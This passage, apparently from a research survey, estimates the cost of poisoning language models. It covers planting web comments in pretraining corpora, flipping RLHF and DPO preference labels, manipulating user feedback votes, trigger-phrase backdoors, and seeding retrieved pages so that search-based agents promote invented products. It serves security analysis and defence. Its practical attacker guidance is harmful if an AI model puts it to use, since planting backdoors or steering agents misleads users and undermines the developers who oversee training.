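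The difference is probably because clean text hardly ever contains a backdoor's trigger, so nothing else in the corpus trains the model on how to respond to it. A false claim about a vaccine, however, competes with all the other training text about vaccines. If this is right, the number of documents needed to spread a claim should grow with the amount of text on its subject, and an obscure subject should be cheaper to poison than a popular one.

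### Five dollars' worth of medical misinformation

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) replaced a small part of The Pile, a public training dataset, with false medical text. Tangermann, in *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation*, quotes their finding that replacing one million of 100 billion training tokens with vaccine misinformation increased harmful content by 4.8%. This took 2,000 articles, which the researchers generated for $5.

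The poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on the usual medical benchmarks, so a developer who ran only those tests would have had no reason to suspect poisoning.

According to TechSpot, the researchers also estimated that attacking the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 would require 40,000 articles and cost under $100. This is twenty times as many articles for a corpus twenty times as large, so the estimate assumes that the attacker's articles must make up a fixed percentage of the corpus. If a fixed number were enough, the cost would stay at $5.

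It hardly matters which assumption is right, because both sums are tiny and neither includes the cost of getting the articles into a corpus. The researchers edited their own copy of The Pile, which amounts to setting p to 1. Their $5 is a good estimate of what the text costs, and it suggests that the cost of writing the text will rarely stop an attacker.

### From a comment box to a corpus

Graf and colleagues estimated the inclusion probability, p, for comments on web pages, using a method called HALFLIFE. They assumed an attacker who posts comments automatically on many sites without knowing which pages a developer will use. p is then the product of three probabilities: that a page has a place to post, that the comment survives text extraction, and that the page survives the developer's filters.

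The pages came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. It supplies 97% of the documents available for Dolma 3 and all of those in FineWeb, another public training corpus. The last column of the table below shows how many of 100,000 crawled pages would remain after each step.

| Step | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 3,400 |
| Text extraction keeps the comment | 71.9% | 2,440 |
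| The page passes rules on length, repetition, blocked sites and so on | 28.8% | 700 |
| The page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% | 280 |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 130 |

The last three steps together let through 5.5% of the pages that reach them, so the inclusion probability is

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

The 3.4% comes from a scan of 181,857 pages in a December 2025 crawl. Graf and colleagues looked for signs of comment software such as WordPress, but a page that shows comments may not accept new ones from strangers. In a larger count from the same crawl, they found 372,883 pages with comments, and 84,429 of them (23%) let people post without an account. The 0.13% figure was calculated as if all pages with comments accepted new ones from strangers.

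To test the later steps without affecting real websites, the researchers replaced existing comments in archived pages with their own text, averaging 37.5 words, and ran the pages through the public tools that prepare text for Dolma 3. They also posted comments to private test copies of WordPress, and the comments appeared in the extracted text as expected. The simulation is a good test of extraction and filtering, but it starts with comments that had already appeared on the page.

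Whether a comment gets through seems to depend much more on the page than on the comment. Pages with their original comments passed the filters 7.2% of the time, not much more than the 5.5% for pages with planted ones. The researchers also had a language model revise the planted comments over several rounds, telling it which earlier ones had passed, but the pass rate did not rise significantly. This makes sense because the filters judge a whole document, and a few sentences under a long recipe hardly change its score. An attacker would probably gain more from choosing better pages than from improving the comments.

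The chance that one attempt succeeds is 0.13%. To affect 0.13% of all crawled pages, an attacker would have to post on every page with comments in the crawl. Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% is larger than Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3, but this comparison makes the attack look bigger than it is.

### Why advertisements fail

Advertising looks like an easier way to put text on other people's pages, since anyone can pay an advertising network to do it. Graf and colleagues also tested advertising, but excluded sponsored articles and other ads that a site's owner approves individually.

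The researchers found more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 archived pages. About 93% were empty, because advertisements load only when a browser runs the page's code, and Common Crawl saves pages without running it. Nearly all the rest were signals the researchers could not classify. They found a few image banners and no text advertisements.

A crawler that runs the code is slightly better at finding advertisements but no better at reading them. When the researchers loaded 10,000 of the pages in an automated browser, about three quarters of the slots held an advertisement inside a separate frame, whose contents browsers keep apart from the surrounding page. Another 5.6% contained readable text, but this was either Google's own topic suggestions or stray code.

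For advertisements, p is effectively zero, so n / p has no finite value. No advertising budget would be large enough, however little each advertisement costs. This could change if developers began to collect text from inside the frames or from images.

### What instruction tuning leaves behind

Getting comments into a corpus helps an attacker only if they affect the finished model. Graf and colleagues trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text that included comments favouring one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. They then gave each model pairs of statements that differed only in which company they favoured, and checked which statement the model assigned a higher probability.

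The comments made the pretrained models more likely to prefer the attacker's company. A model with 1.3 billion parameters trained without the comments preferred that company in 52.5% of comparisons, close to chance. The rate rose to 71.5% when the comments made up 0.1% of the training tokens, and to 63.7% at only 0.001%.

Most of the effect disappeared after instruction tuning, in which the model learns from examples of good answers to users' requests. For the largest model, the gap between the poisoned and clean versions shrank from 19 percentage points to 2.6. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, while the two largest kept less than 15%. Comments that looked like ordinary text, without question-and-answer labels, had no measurable effect on the largest model after tuning. Each pair of companies had only 20 test items, so the remaining two or three points could easily be noise.

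Other studies are more favorable to the attacker. TechSpot reports that instruction tuning did not repair the models that Alber and colleagues had poisoned with medical misinformation. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor that survived post-training in models of up to 4 billion parameters and worked better in the larger ones. In a single run with only 2,500 poisoned documents, however, the backdoor worked on just 1.4% of prompts, even with 32 tries at each.

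In Graf and colleagues' experiments, larger models kept less of the poison, while in Hu and colleagues' experiments they kept more. The two groups planted different behaviours, used different text and measured success differently, so neither trend is a safe guide to a model hundreds of times larger. Neither developers nor attackers can be sure whether the effect of poisoned text will survive post-training.

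### From 250 documents to a number of attempts

Graf and colleagues combine their inclusion probability of 0.13% with the 250-document figure from Souly and colleagues. At that probability, an attacker needs about 190,000 attempts to get 250 documents included. If the attacker skips every page without comments, the first step no longer reduces the probability, which rises to 0.719 × 0.055, or about 4%. The attacker then needs only about 6,300 attempts.

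Someone who checks 190,000 random pages will find comments on about 6,300 of them and post there. The size of the same attack therefore differs by a factor of 30 depending on whether it is measured in pages checked or comments posted.

The price per attempt has to match what is counted as an attempt, whether that is checking a page or posting a comment. Suppose, with invented prices, that checking a page costs a hundredth of a cent and posting a comment costs 10 cents. Checking 190,000 pages then costs $19 and posting 6,300 comments costs $630, for a total of about $650. Charging 10 cents for every page would give $19,000, nearly all of it for comments that nobody posted. An attacker could also do much of the checking on archived copies of pages, as Graf and colleagues did, so the number of comments is closer to the real work than the number of pages.

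Accounts make a difference too. If the attacker posts only where no account is needed, and the 23% from the larger count applies, the figures become:

| What counts as an attempt | Inclusion probability | Attempts for 250 documents |
|---|---|---|
| Any crawled page, if all comment sections are open | 0.13% | 190,000 |
| Any crawled page, if 23% of comment sections are open | 0.03% | 820,000 |
| A page with comments, if all are open | 4.0% | 6,300 |
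| A page with comments, if 23% are open | 0.9% | 28,000 |

An attacker who selects pages more carefully needs fewer attempts. Posting only on English pages would avoid most of the loss at the language filter and reduce the number of attempts from 6,300 to roughly 2,600, if the other rates stayed the same. Graf and colleagues assume that the attacker can run the public filters. An attacker who used them to find pages likely to pass might need only a few hundred posts, not counting any lost to moderation or crawling. Developers who publish their filters are more exposed to this kind of selection than those who keep them secret.

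These figures all assume that a short comment works as well as one of Souly and colleagues' documents, which nobody has shown. Their documents averaged 1,680 tokens, while a 37.5-word comment has about 50. If the amount of poisoned text matters rather than the number of documents, matching their 420,000 tokens would take about 8,400 comments. The attacker would then have to post about 210,000 times on pages with open comments. The smallest dose that Graf and colleagues gave their largest model was roughly 10,000 comments, which is similar to the 8,400 estimated here.

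The two studies also used different kinds of text. Graf and colleagues measured survival for fluent questions and answers. A long block of random characters would probably do worse at the quality filter, and would certainly do worse if the developer had a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. When the researchers tried this, 65% of the claims favouring one company survived, but only 1.2% of the gibberish did. If a developer trained only on rewritten pages, the gibberish attacker would need about 80 times as many attempts. Fluent text is therefore more likely to reach the corpus, but the effect of that kind of text nearly vanished after instruction tuning. The backdoor with the well-known count of 250 uses gibberish, which is much easier to remove.

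### What neither figure includes

The estimates of 190,000 and 6,300 attempts both leave out moderation. Many sites hold comments for approval or delete spam automatically, and Graf and colleagues acknowledge that such defences may not be visible in an archived page. Losses to moderation would be correlated, because about four fifths of the open comment forms they found used WordPress, and a spam filter shared by many WordPress sites could remove most of a campaign at once.

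The researchers started with pages that Common Crawl had already copied, so a new comment can reach a corpus only if a crawler copies the page again while the comment is still there and the developer trains on that later copy. If one comment in five survived moderation and the crawler returned to half the pages in time, the attacker would need 63,000 posts instead of 6,300. Those two rates are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.

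Graf and colleagues also don't put a price on labour. At Alber and colleagues' price, a different 500-token article for each of the 6,300 posts would cost only about $16. But someone still has to write the posting software, keep it working on thousands of differently built sites, get past checks meant to stop automated posting, and perhaps create accounts. Most of this work belongs in F, the fixed cost, and for a campaign this small it could easily cost more than everything else.

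The 5.5% applies to one set of public filters. Other developers may use stricter or looser ones, and the companies with the largest models may run their own crawlers. Some text designed to be useless for training does get into real corpora. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) found one page from an activist tool among more than 443 million FineWeb documents. Graf and colleagues suggest that a developer could also strip comments from pages before training. This would reduce p almost to zero, as it is for advertisements, but the developer would also lose useful comments, such as a reader's correction to a recipe or a working answer to a programming question.

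## The cost of poisoning contributed examples and preference labels

Someone who posts comments across the web doesn't know whether any developer will train on them. Developers also ask people for training data directly, mostly for post-training. They collect votes from users, download datasets that strangers have uploaded to public hubs, and pay annotators to compare answers. An attacker can become a contributor in each case, and the main cost is often getting and keeping that role.

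| Contributor | What the contributor controls | Access required | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator | Which of two answers counts as better | A job with the developer or a labelling firm | The employer, for example by giving several people the same comparison |
| User | The question and the vote, but not the wording of the answer | An account with the service | The developer, when choosing feedback for training |
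| Dataset uploader | Everything in the dataset | An account on the hub, and a developer who picks the dataset | The hub, which may scan files, and the developer |

### What a preference label does

To get a preference label, a developer shows an annotator a prompt and two answers and asks which is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer uses many such labels to train a reward model to score answers, then trains the language model to write answers that score well. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the labels.

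A reward model predicts labels from the difference between two scores:

chance that the annotator prefers A to B = σ(score of A − score of B), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

If two responses have equal scores, each has a predicted 50% chance of being preferred. A 2-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's chance to about 88%. Training adjusts the scores so that these predictions fit the preference labels as well as possible, so someone who changes the labels also changes the scores.

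In *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025) asked how few labels a dishonest annotator would have to change to steer a model toward a chosen behaviour. The annotator cannot edit the prompts or the answers. The attack's cost is the total amount of label change. Labels are written as +1 and −1, so each flip adds 2 to the cost. For the theory, the researchers also allowed labels between these values, as when seven in ten annotators prefer the same answer, and added up the changes in those proportions.

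The method starts from an existing attack and looks for a cheaper one that produces the same reward model. A cheaper one often exists because different sets of labels can produce the same model. The reward model represents each answer as a list of numbers, called features, and scores it by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding the results. If the features stay fixed, the labels affect the weights only through one total per feature, so two sets of labels with the same totals give the same weights.

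### A worked example with five labels

Suppose the only feature is an answer's length, and annotators have compared five pairs of answers. Honest annotators chose the longer answer in four of them.

| Difference in length | Honest label | Attack with three flips | Attack with one flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | longer | shorter | longer |
| 1 | longer | shorter | longer |
| 1 | longer | shorter | longer |
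| 2 | shorter | shorter | shorter |
| 3 | longer | longer | shorter |
| Total where the longer answer won | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Resulting weight on length | 0.58 | −0.26 | −0.26 |

Training finds the weight r at which the predicted total equals the total in the labels:

3 × σ(r) + 2 × σ(2r) + 3 × σ(3r) = total

With honest labels, the total is 6, which gives a positive weight, so the reward model favours longer answers. Both attacks reduce the total to 3, so the weight becomes negative and the model favours shorter ones. Flipping the label on the most unequal pair has the same effect as flipping the labels on three others.

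With thousands of features, nobody could find such a swap by eye. Kusaka and colleagues use a standard optimization program to find the smallest label change that gives every feature the same total as the original attack. The solution may include fractions of a flip, so they round it to labels that annotators could give, which slightly alters the effect.

### When the savings are large

Each feature adds a total that the attacker has to match, and each label gives the attacker one more value to change. When a dataset has fewer labels than features, the attacker usually can't reduce the attack cost. In simulations, Kusaka and colleagues began to see lower attack costs when labels outnumbered features by about five to one.

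They then tested the method on real models with 3,072 to 5,120 features, starting from an attack that flipped 5% of the labels to make a model write longer answers. On HH-RLHF, a dataset of 160,800 comparisons, the method needed 20% to 30% fewer flips. On PKU-SafeRLHF, which has 73,907 comparisons, it needed 8% to 13% fewer. On a dataset of 3,820 comparisons, it did not reduce the number of flips.

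Five percent of HH-RLHF is about 8,000 labels, so even with the largest reduction, 30%, an attacker must still flip about 5,600. The attack with fewer flips was also weaker on that dataset. It made the smallest model's answers 27% longer instead of 55%, about half the effect. The effect fell less for a 7-billion-parameter model, whose answers became 87% longer instead of 108%. The theory assumes that the features stay fixed, but DPO changes the whole model, which may explain the weaker effect. The new counts therefore don't show how many flips the original effect requires, but they suggest that a published number of flips is only an upper bound on the number needed.

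The calculation also assumes that the attacker can see the whole labelled dataset and knows the reward model's features. But annotators see only the tasks their employer gives them. If the employer assigns tasks at random, an annotator who labels a tenth of HH-RLHF will see only about 560 of the 5,600 labels on the list. To flip the others, the annotator would need accomplices or access to the database, and the number of flips doesn't account for either. The annotator loses no money by flipping labels, since the employer pays the same for dishonest and honest labels until someone notices.

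### A minimum number of flips

Most experiments can only show that a certain number of flips is enough. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, also prove that an attack needs at least a certain number. They study DPO with a simplified type of model, in which flipping a label always changes the direction of training by the same amount, however far the training has gone. No flip can contribute more than 2β, where β is a setting the developer chooses. If the attack needs a total change of size G, then

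number of flips ≥ G / (2β)

The same reasoning applies to the example above. The total has to fall by 3, and one label can move it by at most 3, so the attacker needs to flip at least one label. For ordinary language models, the effect of a flip varies during training, so the proof does not directly apply.

Finding which labels to flip takes little computing, at least on a small scale. Yang and colleagues built a test from 50 real comparisons with a known solution of seven label flips, and their faster method found all seven in about a seventh of a millisecond.

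An attack that flips only a few labels has to rely on unusually influential ones, and a developer can look for those too. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) proposes removing or down-weighting the comparisons whose labels would have the most effect if flipped. In the five-label example, the developer would drop the pair with a length difference of 3. This removes the attacker's best target, but the developer also loses the most informative honest label.

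### How large a share the attacker needs

Older studies of data poisoning typically let the attacker poison up to 30% of the samples, according to *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (Ramirez, Kim and colleagues, 2021). The shares are much smaller in work on human feedback. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) describes one study in which an attack needed at least 5% of the data, which the researchers thought might be impractical, and a later one in which an attack sometimes needed only 1%.

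Part of the difference may come from which training stages the attacker can reach. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor that made models comply with harmful requests containing a trigger phrase. They first trained the models on 24,500 example answers, including 4,500 refusals. Poisoning 2% of the refusals, or 90 examples, made the backdoor work more than 90% of the time. Preference training on unpoisoned data afterwards reduced the backdoor's success rate to almost zero.

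In tests on a model with 1.7 billion parameters, an attacker who poisoned only the preference labels had to flip 2% of the pairs for the backdoor to work every time with DPO. With a separate reward model, flipping even 5% had no real effect. Poisoning the refusals as well was far more effective. With 0.5% of the refusals poisoned, flipping 1% of the pairs or less was enough for the backdoor to work nearly every time with DPO. With 2% of the refusals poisoned, flipping 5% of the pairs also worked with a reward model.

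Sanderson and colleagues conclude that an attacker with a fixed budget should split it between the stages. But their budget adds percentages of two different datasets. Half a percent of the refusals is about 22 written examples, while 1% of the preference pairs is a number of flipped labels. The attacker also needs access to both datasets, and getting it through a second job or a partner could easily cost more than the extra labels would have.

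It is also unclear whether these attacks need a certain share of the data or a fixed number of items, like the 250 documents used in the pretraining backdoor. Yang and colleagues cite a theoretical result from 2025 that the number of preference pairs an attacker must add grows in proportion to the size of the dataset. An experiment with user feedback suggests instead that a fixed number may be enough.

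### Votes from ordinary users

In *LLM Hypnosis* by Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), the attacker is an ordinary user who can only write prompts and vote on the answers. The user prompts the model so that it sometimes gives a false answer, then votes for the false answers and against the true ones. If the developer trains on those votes, the model may begin to favour the falsehood with other users too.

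The researchers simulated this with models of about 7 billion parameters. One hundred poisoned examples measurably changed the model's answers to questions about false financial news. Even when the poisoned examples were mixed with 10,000 ordinary ones, the model picked the false headline 73% of the time when given two options, up from 34% before the attack. Success depended mostly on the number of poisoned examples, not their share. Hillel and colleagues suggest this is because the poisoned examples all push the model in one direction, while ordinary feedback covers other topics and doesn't counteract them. The theoretical result gives a different answer, possibly because it concerns an attacker who wants to control the model's behaviour as a whole.

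Answers to open-ended questions were much harder to influence. Invented facts and false news did not appear in them even when 2,000 of 5,000 examples were poisoned, and appeared in 16% of them when 5,000 of 10,000 were. But poisoning 200 of 2,000 examples was enough to make the model write a particular kind of insecure code in 60% of its solutions. The model could already write that code, so the poisoning only had to make it do so more often, whereas an invented fact had to displace what the model had already learned.

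The researchers got false answers out of GPT-5 in 43% of their attempts. At that rate, collecting 100 false answers would take about 230 conversations, which one person could manage in a day. The experiment does not measure how many of the votes would reach a training set, because the researchers added them to it themselves. If a company trained on one vote in a hundred, a hypothetical rate, the attacker would need about 23,000 conversations and probably many accounts. Hillel and colleagues acknowledge that commercial services may have safeguards they could not test.

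### Datasets on public hubs

Someone who uploads a dataset controls all of its contents, but not how much of it a developer uses. If a developer mixes 10,000 uploaded examples into a million others, the uploader controls at most 1% of the combined data. An unknown uploader also has to get noticed, since Hugging Face, the best-known hub, hosts more than 100,000 datasets, according to Fendley and colleagues. No published estimate seems to exist for the chance that a developer will train on a stranger's dataset, the p in the general cost formula.

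Hugging Face's own checks mostly look for malicious code rather than poisoned data. *The Art of Hide and Seek* (2025) describes a scanner that looks for such code in pickle files, a format that can run a program when someone opens it. Hugging Face can also act quickly on a report, and it removed one malicious model within two days, according to *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026). But a dataset with a few hundred dishonest labels contains no malicious code for a scanner to find. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) adds that standard procedures do not cover insiders, or uploaders who impersonate a trusted name. A good reputation is probably more useful to an attacker on a hub than the data, and the attacker may get one through years of honest work or by stealing a single password.

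### The price of making the examples

Unlike annotators and voting users, attackers who upload training examples have to make their own material. *Backdooring Bias into Text-to-Image Models* (Naseh, Roh and colleagues, 2024) estimates the cost of doing this for image generators. The attack used 400 poisoned images with captions to create a backdoor that added an unrequested detail, such as a top hat, whenever a prompt contained two chosen words.

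The images came from Midjourney, a commercial generator, at 2 to 3 cents per attempt. About 80% matched their captions well enough to pass a filter like the one used for LAION-400M, so 400 usable images took 500 attempts and cost $10 to $15. Writing the prompts with GPT-4 cost another $2.80. The total was $12.80 to $17.80, or about 3 to 4.5 cents per usable image. Reusing prompts reduced the total to between $5.30 and $6.30.

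These sums cover only the poisoned images. The training data also included 400 clean images for each of the two trigger words, to teach the model not to react to one word alone. An attacker who had to make the clean images too, at the same price, would pay about three times as much, or roughly $38 to $53. Naseh and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows the type of model and can get the images into its training data, whether as an insider, through an open platform or by posting them online, but they don't put a price on that knowledge or access.

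The prices are from 2024 and have probably fallen since. The newer studies of preference data report how many labels or examples were used, but not their price, so they can't directly update these figures. As with the $5 set of medical articles, the cost of access probably matters more than these prices.

### What papers report about the attacker

Fendley and colleagues reviewed 65 papers on poisoning language models and found few standard measures across tasks. They classed 28 of them as contributing to work on efficiency, meaning how much data an attacker has to poison to get a given effect. Efficiency is usually measured as the poisoned share of the training data.

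As with pretraining data, the percentage of labels changed is not enough on its own to estimate the work involved, because datasets differ in size. One percent of HH-RLHF is about 1,600 labels, while one percent of the smallest dataset that Kusaka and colleagues used is 38. The number of labels also doesn't show whether the attacker needed a job, an account or a stolen password to change them.

The review's own method has the same gap. It records 34 traits for each paper, including the percentage of data poisoned and the number and type of graphics processors, but not money, working hours or the cost of getting access. A reader who wanted to compare the costs of the 65 attacks would have to go back to the original papers and, in most cases, probably estimate them from scratch.

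## The cost of influencing answers that draw on web search

Attackers get feedback much faster when a system searches the web to answer a question than when they target its training data. They can post a text, wait for a search engine to index it, and then ask the system the question. The text is again cheap to produce, and most of the cost lies in getting the system to retrieve it and keep retrieving it.

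### Four steps from a post to an answer

Take the earlier example of a stranger who posts in a forum thread about campsites, and suppose the stranger wants chatbots to recommend a particular one. Four things have to go right:

1. **Write access:** the forum accepts the post and leaves it up.
2. **Retrieval:** a search for the user's question returns the thread, including the new post.
3. **Selection:** the post survives when the system trims the retrieved text, for example by keeping only the passages that best match the question.
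4. **Use:** the model repeats the recommendation instead of ignoring or disputing it.

The chance of changing the answer is the product of the chances of success at each of the four steps, each measured among the cases that passed the step before. If every step succeeded half the time, the attack would work one time in sixteen. An experiment that started at the third step would give a success rate of one in four for the same attack.

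### Studies that start with the text in place

In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2025) wrote five false texts for each question they attacked and added them to a collection of 2,681,468 passages. The system then gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the questions. Each text had to rank among the passages that best matched the question, and it had to lead the model to the chosen answer when the model read nothing else. These two conditions cover retrieval, selection and use, but the researchers assumed that the attacker could already add texts to the collection.

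They defended this assumption by citing Carlini and colleagues' estimate that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia, and concluded that editing a few articles would be enough. But at that rate, an attacker needs about 77 well-timed edits to get five texts into a snapshot. Those texts would target only one question and could affect only systems that use the snapshot.

Later attacks need fewer texts. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) limits the attacker to one text per question. *DiscourseFlip* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines cost as the number of planted documents needed to affect 100 questions. It reports a cost of 500 for PoisonedRAG and 6.8 for its own method, which shifts the opinion expressed across many related questions instead of forcing one wrong answer. Both figures cover only n in the general cost formula, not c or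 p.

Using fewer texts can also weaken an attack. When *SilentRetrieval* (Qian, 2026) repeated PoisonedRAG with one document per question, the success rate fell to 48.2%. Part of the drop may be because Qian also used a smaller collection and had a model judge whether each answer endorsed the false claim, while the original test only checked for the attacker's words.

*ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates of 61% to 91% with one planted document per question, but leaves real write access out of scope. The collections were also small. For one set of 100 questions, the system searched 115 to 127 genuine passages and 100 planted ones, so the attacker had written nearly half of the collection. The attack worked on 86% to 91% of those questions, but on only 61% to 63% of the questions tested on a collection with 9,139 genuine passages. Because the questions differed too,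 size may not explain the whole gap. A text on the open web faces far more competition than it would in either collection.

Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, also assume retrieval by having the search engine in their experiment always return at least one of the attacker's pages for the targeted queries. This is a strong assumption because getting pages into search results is hard enough to support an industry worth more than $80 billion a year, as Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) point out in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*.

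With that step assumed, the 13 models that Chen and colleagues tested recommended the attacker's product in 0.0% to 31.4% of cases, depending on the model. The range is useful for comparing models, but it is of little use for estimating what an attack would cost.

Two of their other results are relevant to cost. On Gemini 3 Flash, the most vulnerable model, the position of the attacker's pages among the ten results made no significant difference, so an attacker may not have to pay for first place. The number of pages mattered much more. When the pages looked like independent sources, attacks succeeded 39% of the time with one page, 55% with two and 77% with three. Repeating the same source did not help.

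Suppose, purely for illustration, that one in ten published pages reaches the top ten search results. An attacker would then need to publish ten pages on average to get one into the results, or about 26 pages for each answer changed. Getting three into the results would take 30 pages on average, or about 39 for each answer changed. Under these assumptions, placing one page takes fewer pages per changed answer, but an attacker who needs to change one particular answer would still prefer to place three, because three are more likely to change it.

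### Would an editor notice?

Qian used a small study to estimate the chance of passing the first step. Three volunteers with experience editing Wikipedia read 150 false passages formatted as Wikipedia paragraphs, 50 from each of three attacks, and judged whether each passage would survive the review that new Wikipedia pages receive.

| Attack | Judged likely to survive | Success rate with one document already in place |
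|---|---|---|
| Qian's method | 78% | 57.5% |
| PoisonedRAG | 34% | 48.2% |
| An older attack by Zhong and colleagues | 12% | not compared here |

In the last column, Qian's method leads PoisonedRAG by only nine percentage points. Multiplying the two columns to account for the chance of surviving review gives about 45% for Qian's method and 16% for PoisonedRAG, an almost threefold difference. The fluent passages take 15 minutes each to compute instead of 12, but an attacker would need far fewer attempts to get one accepted. Qian's method also requires access to the internals of a retrieval model, which the attacker may not have.

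The products are only illustrations because the volunteers gave opinions and nobody submitted the passages to Wikipedia. Qian acknowledges that three people may not represent the editors who patrol new pages. The test also left out account creation, edit history, the surrounding page and later moderation. Any of these could cost an attacker more than writing the passage.

### Pages that keep turning up

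Zhang and colleagues at Cornell Tech studied deep-research agents, which split a question into many web searches and write a long report from the results. An attacker can't predict those searches, and a new page may never appear in the results. But if the agents keep retrieving the same forum threads, the attacker can add a comment to one of them and benefit from the thread's existing place in the results.

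To see how often this happens, the researchers ran 176 questions through three open systems: STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. The questions covered 11 topics, including antivirus software, dating apps and how to cancel a Comcast subscription. Between 17% and 23% of the web addresses retrieved led to user-generated content, and more than half of that content came from Reddit.

These percentages count every address on eight platforms. An attacker can comment on someone else's YouTube video but can't change its title or description, so the share that an attacker could usefully alter is probably smaller.

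The researchers measured how widely one page could reach by its recurrence:

recurrence = questions for which the agent retrieves the page / all questions in the topic

When a page recurs across questions, one comment on it can affect many answers, which lowers the cost per question. OmniThink retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions in a product-comparison topic, a recurrence of 1. In each system, at least 10 of the 11 topics had a page of user-generated content that appeared for two or more questions. STORM and Co-STORM also shared 37 of these pages, so one comment could reach both systems.

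Among commercial products, user-generated content made up 12.1% of the sources cited by Gemini Deep Research, but only three of the 748 (0.4%) cited by OpenAI Deep Research. Posting a comment would presumably be a poor way to influence the OpenAI product, although a system may read pages it doesn't cite.

### What 13 words achieved

The researchers used a program that intercepted each system's search results and, whenever a chosen page appeared, added text promoting an invented product or business. They did not post anything on the web. In the main test, the agents saw only the short excerpts that search engines show, typically about 25 words long, and the program added about 13 more.

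Zhang and colleagues counted an exposure when the search results delivered the altered text to the agent, and a mention when the finished report named the invented product. No report named it without exposure, so

Pr[mention] = Pr[exposure] × Pr[mention given exposure]

For Co-STORM with one altered page, the product is 0.606 × 0.506 = 0.307. In the full-thread test, the agents received whole Reddit threads with about 130 words added at the end.

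| Test | System | Exposure | Mention given exposure | Mention in all reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 words, one page | Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| | STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| | OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |
| 13 words, three pages | Co-STORM | 66.1% | 61.9% | 40.9% |
| | STORM | 87.5% | 52.4% | 45.8% |
| | OmniThink | 78.7% | 41.7% | 32.8% |
| Full threads, three pages | Co-STORM | 35.7% | 52.5% | 18.8% |
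| | STORM | 75.6% | 40.6% | 30.7% |
| | OmniThink | 61.7% | 29.7% | 18.3% |

The study's abstract gives 38–51% as the share of reports that cited the attacker's content, but according to the detailed results, this is the rate of mentions given exposure. The invented product appeared in 22–37% of all reports, and 34–61% of them cited the altered page. A later survey, *Security of Deep Research Agents* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), repeats 38–51% as a citation rate.

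The abstract also gives a citation rate of 30–53% for an attack on an entire subreddit, a topic forum on Reddit. In the results, those figures are again the rate of mentions given exposure, from the test with three full threads. The invented product appeared in 18–31% of all reports in that test.

Altering three pages instead of one raised the overall mention rate by between a quarter and a half, but required three times as many posts. If each post costs the same, altering one well-chosen page is more cost-effective. With three pages altered in both tests, using full threads instead of short excerpts reduced the overall mention rate by a third for STORM and by about half for the other two systems.

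The results also varied by topic. Agents exposed to the planted text named an invented alternative to a roadside-assistance club in 45% to 100% of reports, depending on the system, but an invented cryptocurrency in at most 30%. The rates for single topics are rough. For Co-STORM and the Comcast questions, for example, a text of about 13 words led to a mention in 41% of exposed reports in the main test and 72% in a separate test of text length.

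### What the exposure figures leave out

In Zhang and colleagues' study, the altered text had an effect only if a real search returned the page. But they assumed that the comment had stayed up and that the search engine had indexed it. In the main test, they also assumed that the search engine's excerpt, about 25 words from a whole thread, would include the attacker's words. The study did not measure how often comments survive or how often excerpts include them. If, for illustration, half of all comments survived and the excerpt included half of those, Co-STORM's overall mention rate would fall from 31% to about 8%.

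The researchers also chose their target pages from records of the agents' own searches. An outsider would have to guess from ordinary searches and might choose less useful pages. In the attack runs, OmniThink had no exposures in the product-comparison topic, although one video had earlier appeared for every question in that topic. The search results may have changed in the meantime, leaving the records out of date.

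The full-thread test was harder than a real attack would be in one respect, because the researchers always put their text at the end of the thread, where a system is most likely to cut it off. An attacker might get a comment nearer the top.

In another test, the researchers asked Co-STORM 460 questions about medical supplements, after moderators of supplement forums had reported manipulation. The altered text reached Co-STORM for 99 questions (21.5%), and 46 reports (10% of the total) named the invented compound. That is 46.5% of the questions the text reached, close to the 50.6% in the main test. The overall rate was a third of the main test's, mostly because the questions were more varied, so the altered text reached fewer of them. To cover such a broad subject, an attacker would need to place text on more pages.

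### What each defence costs

Zhang and colleagues measured the effect on report quality of only one defence, blocking all eight platforms. This stopped the attack and reduced the number of sources Co-STORM used per question from 12.5 to 10.2. A grading model's average score for the reports fell from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5, and a measure of how much the sources differed from one another fell from 0.604 to 0.585.

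The measured losses in quality from blocking are tiny, although the researchers warn in the abstract that blocking degrades quality. They caution that the score mostly reflects how well the underlying model writes. A grader may not notice that a report on cancelling a subscription lacks the experience of people who have tried it, so the real loss could be larger. The researchers tested blocking only on Co-STORM.

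Another option is to have a language model inspect each retrieved text. The researchers calculated that inspecting only user-generated content would increase the number of model calls by 7–11%, while inspecting every source would increase it by 33–61%. They did not say how many attacks this would catch or how it would affect the reports.

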